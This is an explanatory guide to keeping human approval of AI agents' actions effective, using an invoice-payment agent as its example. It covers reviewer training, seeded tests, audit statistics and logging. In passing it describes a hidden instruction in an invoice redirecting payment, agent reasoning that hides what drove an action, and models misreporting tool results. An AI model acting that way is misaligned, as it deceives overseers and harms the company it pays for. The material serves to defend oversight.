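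The model generates an agent's written reasoning in the same way as its other output, and the reasoning may omit something that influenced the action. A hidden instruction in an invoice could lead the agent to choose a new account, while its reasoning mentions only that the supplier "updated its details". The reasoning may also be accurate but have no effect on what the agent does. In Tang and colleagues' study, some agents noted a manipulative design in their reasoning and went ahead anyway, so a line such as "I should confirm this account" doesn't show that the agent confirmed it.

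IMDA suggests logging an agent's plan and reasoning so that users can evaluate them. It also cites the software company Workday as a good example because Workday's recruitment agent explains each recommendation, including the data it considered and any uncertainties. Such explanations can help reviewers decide what to check, but reviewers still have to do the checking.

In training, the clerk should practise checking each of the agent's claims against a record. If the agent writes that a colleague has phoned the supplier, she should look for the call record. If there isn't one, she should treat the claim as unconfirmed, however well the agent explains it.

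### Whether oversight wears away the skills it needs

The clerk may get worse at these checks as the agent does more of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually damages the skills that oversight depends on. The paper builds on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more work, its operators get less practice and lose touch with what is happening, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in.

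The invoice clerk used to process invoices herself and learned what each supplier's bills normally look like. Now she sees only 20 payments a day, mostly correct, so her knowledge of the others may fade. Eventually she may no longer be able to tell when a bill is unusual, and so rely more on the agent's description. New clerks would be worse off because they never learn the work.

Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers use people's approvals to train the agent, careless approvals may teach it to produce confident, simple requests that are easy to approve, which would encourage more careless approvals. This could begin in X0PA's system, because the company can use recruiters' overrides and feedback to refine its agents. If recruiters accept rankings without examining them, the agents may learn to treat poor rankings as good ones.

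The position paper argues from other people's research and reports no experiments of its own. Some steps in its argument are better supported than others.

| Step | Support that the paper cites | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of AI weakens critical thinking | Studies of AI users, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model | Measured, but mostly in other tasks |
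| People who oversee coding agents lose touch with the code and take shortcuts | Research on experienced developers, and developers' own accounts | Observed and reported, but without a measured loss of skill |
| Months of oversight make people worse at catching an agent's errors | The steps above and older research on automation | Inferred |
| Careless approvals train agents to encourage more of them | Research on models that flatter their users | Inferred |

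Researchers could test the third step by measuring how many errors reviewers catch before and after six months of overseeing an agent. They would also need a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand. The paper doesn't cite such a study for AI agents. The argument is plausible enough to justify some inexpensive precautions, but it doesn't show how quickly the clerk's skills would fade.

One of three opposing views that Mitchell and colleagues discuss is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks the person to authorise its actions. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and cite research in which improving a model's reasoning made it more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned. People seem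 most likely to adapt where they soon learn of their mistakes, and they often don't with payments.

The paper partly agrees with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argues that better displays can't fix exhausting schedules or a reviewer's unfamiliarity with the work. For an invoice, a good display may solve more of the problem than the paper suggests, because a reviewer needs little skill to see that two account numbers differ. It helps less when a supplier bills for work it never did.

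Mitchell and colleagues dispute the remaining view, that developers will eventually align AI systems so well with people's wishes that oversight becomes unnecessary. They say that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't achieve it if the raters have stopped checking. In any case, a company that needs to approve payments this year can't rely on future alignment.

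IMDA also warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks that train new staff, and that employees may no longer know how to perform critical processes when an agent is unavailable. It advises organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and give people enough training and work to retain them, but doesn't specify how much.

### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, but did not test, enforced breaks, shared shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Breaks should help with fatigue but not with over-trust. Doing some invoices without the agent might reduce over-trust and maintain her skill, because she would see what the work involves and keep practising it.

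With rotation, a clerk who reviews payments only one week in four will know less about each supplier. A sensible compromise would be to keep the same reviewers but vary their tasks during the day. The clerk could spend the first hour on approval requests, then process some invoices by hand. Not having to answer the phone during that hour would also avoid the competition for attention that Parasuraman and Manzey linked to complacency.

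### A training plan for invoice reviewers

The plan below combines the more promising remedies. The times, numbers of cases and pass mark are suggestions for this company, since the research doesn't establish which values work best.

| Part | Content | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Work without the agent | Process 20 invoices from email to payment, with an experienced clerk checking the results | One day |
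| How this agent fails | Study mistakes from testing and past use, including hidden instructions in documents | Two hours |
| Where the facts come from | Learn which parts of a request come from company records and which the agent wrote, and how to open the originals | One hour |
| Practice | Judge 20 requests, with an explanation after each answer | Two hours |
| Test | Judge 40 new requests at the normal pace of two minutes each | 80 minutes |

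Where possible, the practice cases should come from the company's own corrected errors, with supplier details changed. They should include errors that are visible in the request, errors that are not, and unusual but sound payments. One of the seven possible cases below is adapted from Hossain and colleagues' example of the outside auditor.

| Case | What the reviewer should check | Right answer |
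|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that "all details match", but the account is new | The two account numbers | Hold, and phone the number on file |
| A supplier has sent one bill twice under different numbers | Recent payments to the supplier | Reject |
| The agent has applied a policy that the company replaced last year | The date of the policy | Hold, and apply the current policy |
| The agent has read S$1,800 as S$18,000 | The original invoice | Reject, or correct the amount |
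| The agent claims that a colleague confirmed the account | The call record, which is empty | Hold |
| The agent wants to send an auditor a file that should contain only totals | The file, which contains every invoice | Reject |
| A supplier has changed banks, and a colleague has confirmed it by phone | The call record | Approve |

In the test, 20 requests should be wrong and 20 sound. To pass, a reviewer should catch at least 17 of the wrong ones by rejecting, holding or correcting them. She should also reject or needlessly hold no more than two of the sound ones, or she could pass simply by refusing everything. If the wrong cases are equally difficult and *d* is her detection rate, her chance of catching at least 17 is

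**P(17 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 17 to 20**

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 20. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors has a chance of about 2%, while one who catches 90% has a chance of about 87%. A test with only ten wrong requests and a pass mark of nine would separate them less well, at about 5% and 74%. Anyone who fails should practise on the kinds of case she missed and take a new test before approving real payments.

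Passing shows that the clerk can find errors when she expects them. Seeded tests, which place deliberately wrong requests among the real ones, are needed to check whether she still finds errors on an ordinary day, when nearly every request is sound.

Every three months, each reviewer should judge ten new cases. The company should also hold a refresher whenever it changes the model, the payment policy or the layout of the requests. If a reviewer misses a real error, the company should make it a practice case for everyone, without naming the reviewer.

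To keep their skills, reviewers should also process ten invoices a month entirely by hand. At ten minutes an invoice, this takes each of them an hour and 40 minutes. Once a year, the finance team should work for a day with the agent switched off. Processing all 400 invoices by hand would take almost 67 hours, more than eight people can work in a day, so the finance director needs to decide beforehand which suppliers the company will pay first.

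## Auditing whether human approval still works

A clerk who caught 17 of 20 wrong requests in her training test may catch far fewer six months later, after approving more than two thousand sound payments. IMDA's three indicators (override rate, response time and reviewers who differ sharply from the rest) are easy to calculate from approval records, but none measures the share of wrong requests that reviewers catch.

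### What the override rate hides

A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but the right rate depends on how often the agent is wrong. If *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct actions that the reviewer overrides by mistake, the override rate is

**p × d + (1 − p) × f**

The table applies this to two invented companies, for every 1,000 actions.

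| | Careful reviewer, reliable agent | Careless reviewer, unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 2 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |
| Overrides, if the reviewer never rejects a correct action | 1.6 | 2 |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 0.4 | 18 |
| Overrides, if the reviewer also rejects 1% of correct actions | 11.6 | 11.8 |

The two companies' override rates are nearly equal, although one company's reviewer is eight times better at catching errors and the other company lets through 45 times as many errors. A few mistaken rejections make the companies look even more alike, because most overrides are then mistakes.

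Even an override rate of zero over a short period is weak evidence that a reviewer has stopped checking. The careful reviewer has about a 20% chance of overriding nothing in 1,000 actions, which is ten weeks of work at 20 requests a day. A falling rate is no clearer, since a better model could halve both the agent's errors and the reviewer's overrides.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate isn't proof of good oversight either, and recommends combining such figures with a review of individual cases. For the invoice agent, someone could check every override and record whether the clerk was right. Correct overrides would show which errors the agent makes, and mistaken ones would show which requests confuse the clerk.

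### Fast answers and unusual reviewers

A short response time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue, but it may also reflect experience. A clerk who has approved the same cleaning bill every month for three years can recognise it quickly. Still, research on baggage screening gives some reason for concern when response times fall. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there when the items they are searching for become rare.

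In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. Those who caught it also spent more of the task without typing (62%, against 43%), which could mean they were reading or thinking. However, careful reading and time away from the desk would look the same in an approval log.

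Response time is most useful for checks that take a known minimum time. Nobody can phone a supplier in four seconds, so a clerk who approves a first payment to a new account that quickly did not make the call during the review. The auditor should then look for a record of an earlier call. For other requests, it is better to compare each clerk's time with her own usual time for the same kind of payment than with a colleague's.

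Outlier analysis needs similar care. Suppose five clerks share the 1,240 requests that arrive in a quarter. Four of them override about 0.2% of the requests they review, and the fifth overrides 2%. She may be too suspicious, or she may handle most of the new accounts. She may also be the only one who opens the supplier file, in which case coaching her to behave like the others would remove the only check that works.

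Chance also produces outliers. If all five were equally careful and overrode 1% of requests, each would average about 2.5 overrides a quarter. In roughly one out of every five quarters, at least one of them would have six or more.

Agreement among reviewers also doesn't show that they are right. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers, their majority view matched his own label for only 74% of the actions. The auditor should recheck some decisions by the unusual clerk and some by a typical clerk, without knowing who made each one.

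All three indicators become less useful if managers turn them into targets. Suppose reviewers must override 2% of requests while the agent is wrong only 0.2% of the time. At least 18 of every 20 rejections would be mistakes, costing at least S$900 at the earlier estimate of S$50 each. A minimum response time would encourage reviewers to open a request and wait. In laboratory search tasks, forcing people to wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare items.

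### Testing reviewers with known errors

Seeded tests directly measure whether a reviewer catches errors. The company plants requests that contain errors and records whether the reviewer stops each one. It never carries out a planted request, even if the reviewer approves it. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests for organisations that use agents, and suggest adapting past near misses as well as inventing errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise for people who use AI advice, with healthcare as its example.

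Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require the method, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

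US clinical laboratories must also process samples whose true results only the regulator knows. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite both precedents in arguing that AI companies should test the people who review their agents' work. They found no published test of the reviewers who handle alerts from these companies' automated monitors. Anthropic's test of paid coders with a dangerous command was effectively a seeded test, but it didn't involve staff doing their usual work.

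### Why people miss rare errors

On an ordinary day, perhaps one in a hundred of the clerk's requests is wrong, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

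Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, and signs of cancer in mammograms and skin images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices.

Caruso and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the ability to tell targets from everything else, known as sensitivity:

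**sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

**threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]**

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a clerk catches 93% of wrong payments and rejects 7% of correct ones. Her sensitivity is 2.95 and her threshold is 0. If errors become rare and her threshold rises to 0.95, she catches only 70% of wrong payments, even though her sensitivity has not changed. She also rejects fewer than 1% of correct payments, so suppliers complain less and her manager may believe she has improved.

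The experiments may overstate the problem for invoices. A clerk comparing two account numbers at the top of a request has much less to search than someone looking at a crowded suitcase. But attention can fade quickly in office work too. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups were small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

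Seeded tests might also make reviewers more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit without more false alarms. In that study, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. They found more of the rare targets when the session included 50 extra trials with feedback, whether those trials came together or were spread throughout.

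A company should not count on this benefit. In the version with spread-out trials, the extra targets raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Twenty seeded requests among the invoice agent's 1,240 would raise the share of wrong requests only from 1% to about 2.6%. In Becker and colleagues' later experiments, the benefit was greatest for targets that resembled the extra ones and seemed to come from making targets appear more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each image.

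Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets, but only when they received feedback on every trial, probably because it kept confirming that nearly everything was normal. The clerk should therefore learn the result of each seeded test, but telling her she was right after every sound payment could make her more reluctant to report a bad one.

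### How many tests a company needs

If the clerk catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of her detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

**[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

where *r* is the share caught, *n* the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
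|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 64 of 80 | 80% | 70% to 87% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Twenty tests a quarter, at two minutes each, take 40 minutes of a reviewer's time. Over a year they give the company 80 results, enough for a useful estimate if nothing important has changed. If the company also investigates whenever reviewers catch 13 or fewer of the 20, it has a 75% chance each quarter of detecting a fall in the true catch rate from 80% to 60%. It will investigate needlessly in about 9% of quarters when the rate is still 80%.

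The required detection rate depends on how much loss the company can accept. Suppose 1% of the 1,240 requests are wrong, each wrong payment would cost S$10,000 on average, and the company recovers nothing. The wrong requests would total S$124,000 a quarter. If the finance director will accept an expected loss of at most S$50,000, reviewers must catch at least 60% of them. A score of 16 out of 20 doesn't quite establish this, since its interval starts at 58%, but 80 out of 100 does.

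*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a method for deciding whether business agents are ready to use. It similarly treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. A finance director without test results should at least write down the rate she assumes.

The result also helps the company estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers stopped nine confirmed wrong payments in a quarter and caught 15 of 20 seeded ones, there were probably about 12 wrong payments, of which three went out. The interval for 15 of 20 runs from 53% to 89%, so reviewers could plausibly have missed between one and eight.

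All this assumes that seeded errors resemble real ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that seeded errors measure detection only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A company that plants only changed bank accounts doesn't learn whether its clerk would notice a bill for work that the supplier never did.

### Running the tests safely and fairly

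The gate must discard a seeded payment whatever the clerk answers. It should identify the request from a hidden list, and a separate check should stop any payment on that list from reaching the bank. The false account number can belong to a company account that the clerks don't know about, so that the money stays within the company if both controls fail. Seeded payments must not count toward a supplier's weekly limit or enter the ledger, and nobody should train the agent on the clerk's answers to them.

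Making the tests realistic is harder. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some projected threats look wrong on the screen, which could make them easy to recognise as tests. An invented supplier with no payment history would have the same weakness. A better test is a copy of a genuine past request with one fact changed and the linked documents updated to match. Tests should arrive at all times of day, and some should come at the end of a long queue.

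If the clerk decides to phone the supplier, the software should reveal the test before she dials, so that she doesn't alarm a real supplier about a false invoice. Her decision to hold the payment already counts as catching the false invoice.

Staff should know that tests occur, roughly how often, and who sees the results, but not which requests are tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate real detection rates, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Secret testing might give a more accurate figure, but a clerk who discovered it could reasonably conclude that the company was trying to trap her.

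The company should first use the results to examine the request, the workload and the training. They are a poor basis for ranking clerks. If one clerk catches 16 of 20 and another 13 of 20, the second clerk's interval runs from 43% to 82%, which overlaps most of the first clerk's. A persistently low score can justify more training or a change of duties, but neither a low score nor a high number of overrides should affect pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that overruling a system should not harm the career of a reviewer whom the organisation also judges on throughput.

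### Second reviews and real incidents

Because people design the seeded errors, the company also needs to examine real decisions. In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of approved payments without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the agent's conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the agent to find rubber-stamping.

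A random sample of approved payments will rarely contain an error. If 1% of requests are wrong and the clerk catches three-quarters of them, about one approved payment in 400 is wrong. A second reviewer who checks 60 payments and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 5%. The sample should therefore favour riskier cases, such as first payments to new accounts. The second reviewer may also discover that nobody made the required phone call, even when the payment was right.

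The company should also sample the payments that the agent makes without approval, to check whether the right ones are reaching the clerk. A sample of 200 with no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, so an accountant should also search for specific warning signs, such as two similar invoices from one supplier in the same month.

Reid and colleagues also suggest having reviewers reconstruct a completed workflow. The auditor could give a clerk the records of a large payment and ask what happened, what evidence the agent used and when someone could have intervened. If the clerk can't work this out in an hour, the agent's records are too obscure for anyone to judge in two minutes.

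Every real loss deserves a trace back to its approval. The cause determines the remedy:

- If the gate never held the payment, the company should correct the policy or the software.
- If the clerk approved a request that left out the decisive fact, the product team should redesign it.
- If the request showed the fact and she missed it, the auditor should look at her workload that day before deciding that she needs training.
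- If she rejected the payment and a manager reversed her, the problem is her lack of authority.

The auditor should also measure how long the company takes to act once someone knows of a problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not end the run until 2.5 hours after that. For the invoice agent, the auditor would measure the time from an accountant's alert until payments stop.

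Incidents come to light late. In the earlier fraud example, the supplier asked for its money three weeks after the clerk approved the payment. Each quarter's figures will therefore need updating, and a quarter with no known losses may be too recent for any to have surfaced.

### The record an audit needs

IMDA advises organisations to decide what they want from monitoring before choosing what to log, and to prioritise high-risk activities such as financial transactions. It also advises them to make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. Terminal 3's payroll system, for example, writes every step to a tamper-proof ledger. The invoice company needs the following for each approval request.

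| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| The exact proposed call, with the identity of the agent and the versions of its model, instructions and policy | Finding out whether errors increased after a change |
| A copy of the request as the reviewer saw it, with the source of each fact | Judging her decision on what she knew at the time |
| The rule that required approval | Comparing different kinds of payment |
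| The reviewer's identity and her approval limit that day | Confirming that she had authority |
| The times when the request arrived, when she opened it and when she answered | Separating time in the queue from time spent reviewing |
| The documents she opened, and any call record | Seeing whether she had the means to find the error |
| Her answer, any change she made, her reason, and any later reversal | Checking overrides and finding rejections that had no effect |
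| The gate's final check and the bank's reference | Confirming what happened to the money |
| The outcome, added when known | Tracing losses to approvals |

The list of seeded requests belongs in a separate file that reviewers and their managers can't open. The rest of the log also needs restrictions, because it shows what an employee did almost second by second. The company can allow only the auditor to read it and forbid using it to measure productivity.

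### A quarterly audit for the invoice agent

Someone other than the finance director should run the audit, since she owns the agent and some findings may concern her decisions. An internal auditor could plant 20 errors, arrange second reviews of 60 approved payments, sample 200 payments that nobody reviewed, and trace every known loss. The company should adjust the suggested thresholds below as it gathers results.

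| Measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 13 or fewer of 20 | Find the cause, then retrain, redesign or reduce volume as described below |
| Seeded errors caught, by kind | Fewer than half of any kind | Redesign the request to show the evidence for that kind of error |
| Detection on busy days, over the past year | Clearly lower than on quiet days | Reduce the number of requests or add a reviewer |
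| Correct payments rejected | More than 3% | Look for confusing fields in the request |
| Override rate and response time | Less than half or more than twice the usual level | Read the cases before changing anything |
| First payments to new accounts without a call record | Any | Make the gate refuse approval until the record exists |
| Rejections that a manager reversed without a written reason | Any | Restore the rule that only the finance director can reverse one |
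| Wrong payments among those nobody reviewed | Any | Lower the S$5,000 limit or add a trigger |
| Estimated share of requests that are wrong | More than 2% | Narrow the agent's powers, for example to suppliers with a long payment history |
| Expected loss from missed errors | More than S$50,000 in two successive quarters | Withdraw the agent's payment tool and have employees send the payments it prepares |

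After a serious loss or a change of model, the company should run the seeded tests again as soon as the agent is back in use, without waiting for the next quarter. In the meantime, it should lower the S$5,000 limit if it has enough reviewers.

To choose between retraining, redesign and lower volume, the auditor can give reviewers similar cases with plenty of time, a test adapted from a comparison by Reid and colleagues. If reviewers catch the errors then but not during normal work, they probably have too little time or have to search too hard for the evidence. If reviewers still miss the errors with the evidence in front of them, they need training.

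Suppose the first audit finds an override rate of 1.1% and a typical response time of 95 seconds, both about the same as usual. The clerk has caught nine of ten changed bank accounts but only four of ten duplicate bills, and her total of 13 out of 20 triggers an investigation. That 65% may still overstate how well she catches real errors. If four in five of the company's real errors are duplicate bills, she would catch only about half of all real errors.

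The auditor gives her six more duplicates and an hour to judge them. She finds five by opening each supplier's payment history, which takes longer than the two minutes she normally has, so retraining her would achieve little. Instead, the product team adds the supplier's last three payments to the request. The auditor prepares ten new duplicates for the next quarter, with different suppliers and amounts so she can't recognise them from the first test.
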